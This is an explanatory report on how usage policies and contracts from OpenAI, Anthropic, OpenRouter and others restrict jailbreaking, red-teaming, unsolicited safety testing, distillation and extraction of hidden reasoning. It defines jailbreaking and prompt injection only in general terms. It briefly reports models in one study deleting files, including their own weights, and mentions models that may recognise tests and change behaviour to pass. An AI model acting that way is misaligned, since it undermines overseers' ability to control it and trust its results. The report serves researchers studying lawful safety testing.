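# How AI providers' usage policies and codes of conduct limit testing and red-teaming

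## What usage policies are and whom they bind

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. They publish rules on what people may do with these models, usually called a usage policy or acceptable use policy; Microsoft calls its version a code of conduct. Most of the rules concern harm to other people, such as weapons, fraud or the sexual abuse of children, but a few protect the model and the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both forbid users to bypass safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing". These bans apply equally to criminals and to academics or hobbyists who look for flaws in order to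 report them.

The present system, in which providers give open access and look for violations afterwards, dates from 2022. According to OpenAI's changelog, developers once had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement in November, and said it would instead look for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods". Almost anyone can now open an account without explaining why, and the provider relies on monitoring how people use the service to detect breaches, some of which it may miss.

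Usage policies change often. OpenAI's current version took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's latest took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, with new examples for a model that now works longer and more independently.

### The stack of documents

A usage policy supplements an underlying contract, which usually has one version for individuals and another for businesses. Extra rules apply to particular products. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* list these documents in much the same way.

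| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with individuals | Consumer Terms of Service | Terms of use |
| Contract with businesses and developers | Commercial Terms of Service | Services agreement |
| Rules on use | Usage Policy | Usage policies |
| Rules for particular products | Service Specific Terms | Service terms, plus separate terms for some features |

Which contract applies depends on the account more than on the software. Someone who runs Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on a personal Pro plan does so under the consumer terms, while a colleague who runs the same tool through the company's API account does so under the commercial terms. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends prompts to a model.)

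The contract gives the usage policy its force. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer enters the agreement by consenting electronically or by starting to use the service, whichever comes first. Clause D.2 then limits the customer and its users to uses that comply with the terms, including the Usage Policy, the list of supported countries and the product-specific terms. It incorporates each of these "by reference", an ordinary drafting technique in which a contract names an outside document to make its text part of the agreement. A customer who violates the Usage Policy therefore breaches the contract.

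Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users is violating the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. The customer must answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it is using the service. If a third party sues Anthropic over use that violated the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and cover the resulting costs. The contract generally caps liability at twelve months of fees, but the cap does not apply to this duty.

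Individuals are bound more directly, because they agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) by using the service, and that contract expressly includes the Acceptable Use Policy. The terms also add their own restrictions, including a ban on operating the service by script or bot without an API key or explicit permission. Anyone who wants to send a model several thousand test prompts automatically will therefore generally need an API key, which brings them under the commercial terms.

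Providers can also change these contracts on their own. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms take effect 30 days after it posts them, and consumers who keep using the service after an update thereby agree to it. A long research project may well begin under one set of rules and end under another. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override its general terms for the product concerned where the two conflict, so a tester has to read both.

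### Whom the rules reach

Anthropic applies its policy to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products. That covers users of the Claude apps, developers who use the API, customers who get Claude through a cloud company or authorised reseller, and end users of other firms' products that include Claude.

The last group is hard to bind because a person who types into an insurer's chatbot may never have seen Anthropic's terms, let alone accepted them. Providers therefore hold the business customer responsible. Anthropic's commercial customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, and those on its Team and Enterprise plans must tell their users that the Usage Policy applies. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement made customers promise not to "permit End Users" to break its policies. If an end user broke them anyway, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that person's account,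 and could do so itself if the customer was slow to act.

The customer in turn has a reason to pass the rules on. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software vendor Optro, is little more than a table of the use policies of its model suppliers: Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. A tester of such a product may have to consider the vendor's contract, the cloud company's rules and the model provider's policy at once.

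Selling through a cloud platform can also limit what the provider sees of its users' activity. Anthropic (2024) incorporated its use policy into the terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's Vertex platform, and asked them to make "reasonable efforts" to hold their own users to it. To monitor compliance, Anthropic received usage data such as the volume of a customer's traffic, but not the content of prompts and answers.

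Usage policies do not bind everyone equally. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case. The published policy applies to anyone who has not negotiated different terms. That includes nearly all independent testers, meaning outsiders who work without the provider's permission, usually through an ordinary account.

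### When the model can be downloaded

Everything so far has been about hosted models, which run on the provider's servers or a cloud partner's. Some developers instead release the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately.

A licence takes the place of the service contract. Some licences restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates an acceptable use policy by reference, much as Anthropic's commercial terms do, and allows Meta to terminate the licence for a breach. Other licences have no such restrictions, including the MIT licence, under which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025. This short, standard software licence lets people do almost anything provided they keep the copyright notice.

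Even a restrictive licence is harder to enforce once users have downloaded the weights. The developer cannot see their prompts and has no accounts to slow down or close. It can terminate the licence, but the user still has the file, so the remaining remedy is to find the user and go to court. The user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

Running an open model themselves gives testers a lot of practical freedom, since nobody can cut off their work halfway through and they can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. This does not help much with testing the hosted products that most people use, because those products' filters and account monitoring sit outside the weights, and the leading American companies do not release the weights of their strongest models. If a company hosts the same open model on its servers, its own terms apply to the people who use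 the model there.

### How providers enforce the rules

Enforcement on a hosted service starts with software that scans the traffic. At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team runs this detection and monitoring. Some filters block or limit answers in real time.

Anthropic states that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. Filters are set cautiously, so a virologist's ordinary question can trigger one. Anthropic runs programmes for two sensitive fields, cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. It forbids users to try to trick a filter into letting a question through unless they have prior authorisation.

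If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, throttle the account (slow the rate at which it can send requests), limit its access, suspend it or terminate it. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to take these steps in order. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole API account, so one member of a research group who sends adversarial prompts can bring a warning on an account that the whole group shares. On consumer accounts, Anthropic will train on material that its systems have flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training, so an attack that a tester invents on a personal account may become training data before the tester has published it.

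A user who loses an account can appeal through a form and can usually still log in to export data. OpenAI also offers appeals. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct (April 2025) allowed the company to remove access at its "sole discretion".

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. For the same months a year earlier, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. Bans rose more than sixteenfold, and reversals rose from roughly 3% of appeals to roughly 11%. Part of the rise in bans may come from a broader count, since the 2026 total covers breaches of every kind, including sign-ups from unsupported countries, whereas the 2025 report covered only enforcement of the Usage Policy. These figures are weak evidence about researchers because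 neither report separates people who were testing the model from spammers and fraudsters. Still, the higher share of successful appeals suggests that wrongful bans are common enough to worry someone whose work depends on one account.

### Documents with similar names

Microsoft's code of conduct serves as a usage policy. It binds every customer of Microsoft's AI services and applies on top of the Product Terms, the general contract for Microsoft's online services. Like other usage policies, it lists forbidden uses and content, but it also imposes positive duties on customers, such as testing the applications they build "thoroughly, continuously". Microsoft continues to revise the Product Terms, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records a clarification on 15 November 2026 to the terms on responsible use of its AI services.

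The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is similar in name to providers' codes of conduct but applies to the providers themselves. They sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it places no duties on their users.

Some providers also publish documents on how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents guide training and do not define what a user may do. A model may therefore refuse a request that the usage policy allows, or comply with one that the policy forbids. A user who makes a forbidden request still breaches the policy if the model complies, because the user's contract is with the company.

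A vulnerability disclosure policy is for people who have found a flaw and want to report it. OpenAI lists one that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and a separate policy for flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages separate vulnerability reporting, a bug bounty for model safety (a scheme that pays for reported flaws) and exceptions to the Usage Policy. Vulnerability disclosure policies were developed for conventional software bugs, such as a login page that admits unauthorized users, and may not cover a prompt that gets a model to produce dangerous instructions.

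### Kinds of testing

Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any systematic attempt to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. Benchmarking is evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that results for different models are comparable. Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, by looking for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour or expose a weakness. Jailbreaking is the technique of wording a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have stopped, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Red-teamers do this to find out whether the safeguards can be bypassed, while other people do it to get the answer. Prompt injection is a related technique in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

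Benchmarking and unsolicited safety testing can overlap. If a researcher sends a model 300 plainly worded dangerous requests and counts the refusals, the exercise is a benchmark and involves no trickery, but it is also a safety test that the provider may not have asked for. OpenAI expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within its limits on training other models, and bans unsolicited safety testing in the same document, but defines neither.

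Testing a model also differs from using a model to test something else. A security consultant who asks Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a bank's website is testing the bank. Under Anthropic's policy, that work requires permission from the bank, as owner of the system, while jailbreaking Claude requires permission from Anthropic. The consultant may need both. If Claude's real-time filters block a legitimate test, the bank's consent doesn't entitle the consultant to bypass them, but the consultant can apply to Anthropic for adjusted access.

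## Rules against defeating safeguards and testing safety unasked

A ban on bypassing safeguards, or circumvention clause, applies only to people who try to defeat them. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is broader because it can also apply to people who don't try to bypass anything. OpenAI and Anthropic can both permit tests they otherwise forbid, but neither policy has an exception that independent testers can rely on without asking.

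### The current clauses

OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, lists purposes for which "you cannot use our services", including "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define either term or give examples. The same list includes threats, weapons development and real-money gambling. A user who breaks the rules may lose access or face "other penalties", which OpenAI does not specify.

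"Unsolicited safety testing" is the harder phrase to interpret. Someone can test safety without trickery, for example by asking a plain question about medicine doses and judging the answer. "Unsolicited" presumably means that OpenAI did not ask for the test. Taken literally, the phrase would then cover a consultant hired by a hospital to test a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. It would even cover a parent who tries a few questions on ChatGPT before letting a child use it, which OpenAI can hardly have intended.

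It is unclear whose systems the ban on safety testing covers. The list concerns uses of OpenAI's services, so the ban could be aimed at people who use ChatGPT to probe other companies' systems uninvited. It more likely covers tests of OpenAI's own models, because a separate entry already forbids breaching another's system and the ban on safety testing appears directly above the ban on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards.

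OpenAI's permission for evaluation and benchmarking, which was not in the October 2025 version, probably offers safety researchers less than it seems to. It applies only "within these boundaries", which most naturally means the limits on training other models, because the permission comes at the end of the section on that subject. On this reading, OpenAI is reassuring customers that comparing models does not count as forbidden training, and the ban on unsolicited safety testing stays in place. If a researcher's benchmark measures safety, both the permission and the ban could apply, and the policy has no rule for deciding which prevails.

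A narrower clause in the same section bars users from trying to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. OpenAI does not define the term, but it presumably means the reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that the company hides from users. This material interests safety researchers because it may help them work out why a model behaved as it did.

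OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a research group that changed its methods might need a new one. OpenAI's only example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The policy does not rule out an exception for safety testing, but it includes no instructions for applying.

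Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Its circumvention clause, under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", says users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" without "prior authorization from Anthropic". The clause's two examples are getting around the sign-up or log-in process and "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and it mentions jailbreaking and prompt injection under the second.

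The word "intentionally" protects a user who finds a jailbreak by accident, but perhaps not one who then repeats it to confirm the finding.

This clause is broader than Anthropic's June 2024 version, which banned bypassing restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without an approved use case. Under that version, a researcher who bypassed a chemistry filter to find out whether it was blocking harmless questions could have argued that harmful outputs were not the purpose. That argument no longer works because the current clause mentions harmful outputs only as an example.

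Other sections of Anthropic's policy exempt some research. The section on computer systems allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and the section on surveillance allows "authorized security research". Each exemption applies only to its own section, and the section on platform abuse has none. That section also forbids using a different account to get around a ban, so a banned tester may not finish a study on a colleague's account.

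Anthropic has no general ban on unsolicited safety testing. Testers who do not bypass safeguards do not need the company's permission under the circumvention clause, but the policy's content rules still apply to them.

### How OpenAI dropped its research exception

OpenAI's rules used to be more permissive. In an earlier version, reproduced on WiredWhite AI's website, OpenAI told users "don't circumvent safeguards or safety mitigations in our services unless supported by OpenAI". It gave members of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside specialists, as an example of people with its support. It also exempted research that followed its Sharing & Publication Policy.

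The copy is undated, but its four short rules for "any OpenAI service" fit the "universal" prohibitions that Bai (2024) describes in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. Bai reports that OpenAI introduced them on 10 January 2024.

Researchers did not need advance approval to use the research exception. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomed publications about its API and said that outsiders should be able to evaluate its products "especially to understand and improve potential weaknesses and safety or bias problems". It asked researchers to report safety and security issues immediately through its disclosure programme, and warned that it might take "appropriate actions" over publications on security or misuse. OpenAI considered red-teaming and the reliability of models under adversarial inputs to be especially important research directions. A university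 group could therefore decide for itself that its jailbreaking study met the conditions and begin work.

The protection was imperfect. The policy discussed research on the API, so it was somewhat unclear whether it covered studies of ChatGPT. Its sample acknowledgement for authors mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020, so OpenAI probably wrote the policy without today's jailbreaking research in mind. The rules for posting outputs on social media told users not to share anything that broke the content policy or might offend others, which could conflict with publishing examples of a model's failures. Still, an independent tester who lost an account could cite a written exception in an appeal.

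A copy of OpenAI's policy printed on 3 October 2025, which the software company Databricks keeps on its documentation site, no longer has that exception. It contains the two flat bans, with an effective date of 29 October. The change removed the exception for researchers who circumvented safeguards, and people who tested safety without circumventing anything came under a ban for the first time.

OpenAI's changelog records only one other revision between January 2024 and October 2025, a January 2025 update to its universal policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The exception could have disappeared then, but October is more likely, because the October revision introduced a new list of banned uses and the stated purpose of the January one had little to do with research.

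OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for removing the exception or adding the ban. It describes the October revision only as reflecting "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". A plausible guess is that researchers could claim the exception for themselves, so anyone pretending to be a researcher could claim it too. The latest revision left both bans unchanged. OpenAI's summary of that revision covers training, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and intermediaries.

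### How the rule passes through an intermediary

Many testers reach models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one account, making it convenient to run the same test on a dozen models. But OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* policy requires customers to get approval before testing models for prompt injection, jailbreaking or "other adversarial scenarios". The rule also covers any attempt to make a model behave in ways that violate its terms of service.

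OpenRouter calls red-teaming a valuable part of safety research but says it restricts the practice because most of its providers' terms "do not support red-teaming". Customers who red-team without approval risk bans by individual providers, restricted access to models or a ban from the whole platform. A platform-wide ban could end a comparative study even if only one company objected to the tests.

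To apply, a customer emails a description of the research, the models and providers to be tested, the types of technique and the expected timeline. OpenRouter usually takes five business days and decides at its own discretion. The requirement to list techniques in advance suits a benchmark better than exploratory red-teaming, in which testers often choose their next step based on the model's last response.

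Approval lets OpenRouter coordinate with providers and keep the customer's account from being flagged. OpenRouter's approval might not count as the "prior authorization from Anthropic" that Anthropic requires, so a cautious tester would want Anthropic's written agreement too.

The rule has no exemption for open models, so someone who may freely attack a downloaded model under an MIT licence needs approval to attack the same model through OpenRouter. Even with OpenRouter's "zero data retention" setting on, some safety classifiers check prompts in transit and can flag them.

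Intermediaries may soon have more reason to police testers. Since 20 November 2026, platforms have needed OpenAI's review and approval to give third parties direct access to its models. Companies that only build an OpenAI model into an application don't need this approval. An intermediary that tolerates unauthorised red-teaming could put its own access at risk.

The table compares these rules, including the earlier versions.

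| Rules | What they forbid | Exception for research | Who can authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Unsolicited safety testing; circumventing safeguards; extracting protected reasoning | None for safety testing. Evaluation and benchmarking allowed within the limits on training | OpenAI, case by case, for specific partners |
| OpenAI's earlier rule, in the copy at WiredWhite AI | Circumventing safeguards or safety mitigations | Research that followed the Sharing & Publication Policy | OpenAI, for example through its Red Teaming Network |
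| Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | Intentionally bypassing or interfering with capabilities, restrictions or guardrails | None in the clause | Anthropic, in advance |
| Anthropic, from 6 June 2024 | Intentionally bypassing restrictions in order to obtain harmful outputs | None in the clause | Anthropic, for an approved use case |
| OpenRouter | Red-teaming any model on the platform without approval | None without approval | OpenRouter, at its discretion |

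### Applying the rules to particular tests

A published benchmark of plainly worded dangerous requests probably does not breach Anthropic's circumvention clause, since the researcher uses no trick. The clause mentions "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which could describe a plain request, but its examples include jailbreaking and prompt injection, which suggest it means more devious methods.

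The rules on content pose a larger difficulty. Anthropic prohibits "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm and "requesting methods" of food restriction or purging. A benchmark question on these subjects may therefore breach the policy as soon as the researcher sends it, whatever the model answers, and Anthropic makes no exception there for tests. OpenAI's equivalent rule bans the "promotion or facilitation" of self-harm and disordered eating. A request sent only to measure refusals does not obviously do either. But the benchmark measures safety and OpenAI did not ask for it, so the ban on unsolicited testing seems to apply despite the permission for benchmarking. A researcher who adds jailbreaks to the requests needs permission from both companies.

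A bias audit is less likely to break these rules. Auditors usually change one detail, such as the name on a job application, and compare the model's answers, which does not circumvent any safeguard. Both companies require human involvement when a model helps to make employment decisions, but an audit with invented applicants makes no decisions about real people. It is less clear whether OpenAI regards bias as a matter of safety. Its older publication policy referred to "safety or bias problems", as if these were separate, and listed fairness apart from misuse as a research topic. That supports treating the audit as ordinary evaluation, which OpenAI allows. The distinction between bias and safety is harder to maintain if the auditor is checking whether a model gives some groups of patients worse medical advice.

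A journalist who poses as a 14-year-old and asks a chatbot about extreme dieting comes much closer to what "unsolicited safety testing" appears to mean, because the journalist is checking a protection for children without being asked by the company. OpenAI also bans "impersonation", but lists it with fraud and scams, and the journalist deceives only the chatbot. Its ban on exposing minors to harmful content should not apply because no minor takes part.

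Pretending to be young does not in itself defeat Claude's safeguards, and may well make Claude more careful. The dieting question could still break Anthropic's rule against requesting methods of food restriction. Both companies forbid sexual roleplay involving a minor, and Anthropic explicitly extends its ban to fiction, so a journalist would break the rules by requesting such a scene as a test. Anthropic also reports cases to the authorities if it detects that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse, so a convincing invented child could lead to a real report. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules, but that exemption does not cover tests of Claude.

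OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their applications to make sure they withstand adversarial input. A developer who follows this advice has a good argument that the test does not count as unsolicited.

The ban on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards causes more trouble. For example, an insurer's chatbot may combine the insurer's own filter, which keeps conversations on insurance, with a model that OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who get the chatbot to discuss football have defeated only the insurer's filter, but if they get it to explain how to make a weapon, they have probably defeated OpenAI's safeguards as well. OpenAI's usage policy has no exception for the testing it advises developers to do, and testers cannot always tell in advance which safeguards an attack will defeat.

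Anthropic's wording leads to a similar division. It protects guardrails "established within our products", so a firm may attack filters it has added itself but needs authorisation to jailbreak the underlying Claude model. The exemption for research on "systems you own or operate" does not remove this requirement, because it belongs to the section on compromising computer systems. Microsoft tells customers in its code of conduct to test their applications thoroughly, and some firms also have a legal duty to test, but the model's provider may object to the most informative tests.

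### Studies that put a model under hostile pressure

Some researchers subject a model to long runs of insults, threats or manipulation to see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's policy now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a rule that could apply to these researchers. The same list forbids harassment of people and content that glorifies cruelty to animals.

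Anthropic is unsure whether its models' interests count morally, and has taken some inexpensive precautions in case they do. According to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), the company said its ban on cruelty to Claude was for "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The ban excluded "model testing and research", as well as ordinary frustration, pushback and dark fiction. Sood (2026) also writes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the clause does not target legitimate testing.

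Researchers get a clearer exclusion here than under the circumvention clause, but Anthropic put it in the announcement and left it out of the policy, which is the document the contract incorporates. In a dispute, a researcher would have to rely mainly on the word "needless" and could cite the announcement as evidence of what it means. A well-designed experiment has a purpose, so the argument that it isn't needless looks strong. But the purpose may not be "discernible", since someone reviewing the conversation may see only the abuse and not the research plan behind it.

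Anthropic's enforcement is also unusual because it relies mainly on Claude's ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, which is available on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. Sood points out that the policy doesn't explicitly make cruelty grounds for a ban, but Anthropic can suspend accounts for any suspected violation.

Claude's ability to end conversations can damage a study even if Anthropic never objects to the research. Claude may end a conversation before the planned number of turns, and it is most likely to do so in the most hostile conversations. If researchers analyse only the completed conversations, their results will underrepresent how the model behaves under severe pressure. Anthropic's announcement mentions the ability only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, so researchers who run scripted conversations through the API may avoid the problem.

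In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect them. SmarterArticles traces the evidence behind this to Anthropic's pre-release tests of Opus 4, in which the model showed a consistent aversion to harm and apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. The case for protecting models from abuse therefore came partly from experiments that exposed a model to harmful conversations, which is a good reason to keep such research outside the ban.

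The research exclusion applies only to cruelty. If hostile pressure leads Claude to give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented, the researcher may have bypassed a guardrail and would need prior authorisation. OpenAI's usage policy has no clause on cruelty to models, and its ban on harassment appears in a section on protecting people. But a study of whether an OpenAI model becomes unsafe under pressure looks like safety testing, so the researcher would need a request or an exception from OpenAI.

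Researchers can avoid these clauses by working with open models, as they have in some of the most extreme experiments. In September 2026, Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg posted *The Pain Axis*, which SmarterArticles describes. They looked in 25 open-weight models for a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to pain, as distinct from fear or sadness. When they strengthened this pattern, the models expressed more worthlessness and failure, and chose far more often to delete files, including their own weights. Strengthening a fear pattern by a matching amount did not produce the same choices. This is evidence about safety as well as welfare, and an ordinary customer could not collect it from a hosted model because the method requires access to the model's internals.

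A project called the AI Torture Chamber then applied the same technique at higher strengths to open models from Alibaba, Mistral and others. Anthropic's ban did not apply because the project never used Claude. The project still depended on GitHub for hosting, and GitHub added a content warning after a post on X urged people to report the project. Press accounts conflict on whether the project also disappeared from public view for a time, but SmarterArticles cites a GitHub spokesperson as saying the company did not remove it.

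## Rules on what may be built with a model

Providers also restrict what customers make with a model. A non-compete clause bars customers from using the service to build a competing product. An output-training clause bars them from training other models on the model's answers. A reverse-engineering clause bars them from working out the model's inner design or extracting reasoning that the provider hides.

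A project can breach one of these clauses without breaching the others. A start-up that has Claude write the software for a rival chatbot may breach a non-compete clause even if it trains nothing on Claude's answers. A student who trains a toy model on those answers competes with nobody but may breach an output-training clause. Someone who builds nothing and only tries to work out how large the model is may breach a reverse-engineering clause.

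Output-training clauses mainly target distillation, which means prompting one model to generate training data for another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI has offered its customers tools for this, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from trying to discover the "underlying components" of its models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the current contract for individuals, keeps both bans almost word for word. OpenAI's *Business terms* also mention "model extraction or stealing attacks", which are attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. Those terms relax the ban on competing models by letting customers train classifiers (models that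 sort data into categories) for their own use, and fine-tune models that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* allows a "Permitted Exception", which probably covers the same uses.

### OpenAI's section on training other models

The older wording left it unclear what counts as using output to "develop" a model. The section OpenAI added to its usage policy in November 2026 is much more specific. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or outputs to "generate, prepare, select, or supply" training material or signals for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services.

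Training material includes data, tasks, rubrics for marking answers, and simulated environments for training models. Signals include labels, scores, rankings, rewards and corrections. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to filter or validate training data either. A developer could therefore break the rule by using an OpenAI model to remove weak examples from a dataset written entirely by people.

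The ban on grading makes sense given how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the score each one receives, so a company can benefit from another model's scores without copying its text. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the Chinese company DeepSeek effectively used Claude as a "reward model", the component that scores the answers.

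OpenAI's restrictions apply even to people who do this work for someone else and never train a model themselves. They also apply when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for training. Suppose an evaluation firm uses an OpenAI model to mark Mistral's answers to dangerous requests, and sends Mistral the marks. That is ordinary evaluation, but if Mistral then retrains its model on the marked answers to make it refuse more reliably, the marks have become feedback for a competing model, and the firm may have breached the policy by supplying them. This sequence is normal, since developers pay for safety tests largely to fix what the testers find.

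OpenAI permits evaluation and benchmarking only if nothing from that work is used to train a substitute. A customer's contract may expressly permit more. The evaluation firm in the example would probably need such a term or a case-by-case exception from OpenAI.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta forbid

Anthropic forbids users to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, and gives "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples. The ban applies whether or not the new model competes with Claude, so it covers even a classroom exercise. It is less explicit than OpenAI's about grading and filtering. A score from Claude is an output, and using it to reward a model is a form of training, so the ban probably covers that use. It is less clear whether the ban covers using Claude to discard bad training examples.

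Anthropic has non-compete clauses too. Kotlikov notes in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that its consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products. Its commercial terms contain a similar ban that also covers training competing models. Because the usage policy is part of both contracts, a researcher whose small model doesn't compete with anything still has to comply with that policy's broader ban on training.

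Google's Gemini API terms resemble OpenAI's older rule. Developers may not use the service to build models that compete with it, or try to extract its components. Toner reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all considered distillation by Chinese companies a breach of their terms.

Meta has become more permissive. Its Llama 2 licence of 2023 barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta began to allow this, provided that anyone who distributes the resulting model puts "Llama" at the start of its name. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 doesn't restrict training.

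### A safety study under both policies

The difference between OpenAI's wording and Anthropic's matters for a common kind of safety research, in which researchers deliberately train a fault into a small model to study it. They call the result a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. For example, a university group studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, might ask a hosted model to write 5,000 flattering answers, train a small open model on them, test remedies, and have the hosted model grade the results. The group would then publish everything so that others can check the work.

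| Step | If the hosted model is OpenAI's | If the hosted model is Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Train the small model on the flattering answers | No breach, because nobody intends the small model as a substitute | Needs prior authorisation |
| Grade the small model's behaviour and report the scores | No breach; this is evaluation | No breach; grading alone trains nothing |
| Use the grades as rewards in further training | No breach, for the same reason as the first step | Probably needs prior authorisation |
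| Publish the 5,000 answers | Probably no breach, unless the group supplies them to train a rival model | Probably no breach, because publishing is not training |

Anthropic's rule is stricter here, even though a small model that flatters people is no threat to anyone. OpenAI's rule becomes harder to apply if the group finds a way to fix sycophancy and releases an improved assistant, because that assistant might well count as an alternative to ChatGPT.

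A safety filter could run into the same problem. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools that detect harmful content, so a free filter trained on OpenAI outputs might substitute for one of its "services". The business terms let customers train classifiers only if they do not distribute them, and researchers generally want other people to use their filters.

The group could avoid both policies by having an open model write the flattering answers. This would work for many studies, but not for a study of what a small model learns from Claude in particular.

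### Publishing transcripts

Researchers who publish transcripts of their tests cannot control who trains on them later. OpenAI's contract with individuals gives users ownership of the output. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford argued from an earlier version of that contract that users can therefore release outputs under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind people who download the data. That seems right for a downloader who has never agreed to OpenAI's terms. A downloader who is an OpenAI customer has promised not to put OpenAI's outputs to the uses it restricts, wherever the outputs came from.

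The researchers' own position is less certain than when Hartford wrote, because OpenAI now forbids customers to "supply" training material even if someone else does the training. The ban covers material for models intended as substitutes, which suggests that OpenAI means deliberate suppliers. A group that posts red-teaming transcripts so that readers can verify its findings is not supplying them for such models, but it might be if it gave the same file to a rival developer that requested it.

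Software that monitors accounts can also mistake large evaluations for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A researcher running a benchmark also sends thousands of similar prompts, though usually from one account. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has warned US lawmakers that measures against distillation could inadvertently criminalise standard academic benchmarking.

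### Studying a model's reasoning

OpenAI forbids users to extract a model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as "the model's internal record for working through a task". A safety researcher might look in this record for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass, which the final answer would not usually reveal.

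In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering but showed users only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the rest. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed users who tried to find out more, telling them to stop or risk losing access. Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of these emails after a red-teaming session.

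OpenAI's technical defences against extracting a model's reasoning are now much stronger. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal red-teaming benchmark, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The API also discards a model's reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. This prevents a useful experiment in which a researcher keeps the reasoning, changes the question and checks whether the answer follows the reasoning or the new question.

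O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it for oversight. The reasoning is not always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but it often gives the first sign that an autonomous process has gone wrong. Users who can't see it may notice a problem only after the model has done something destructive.

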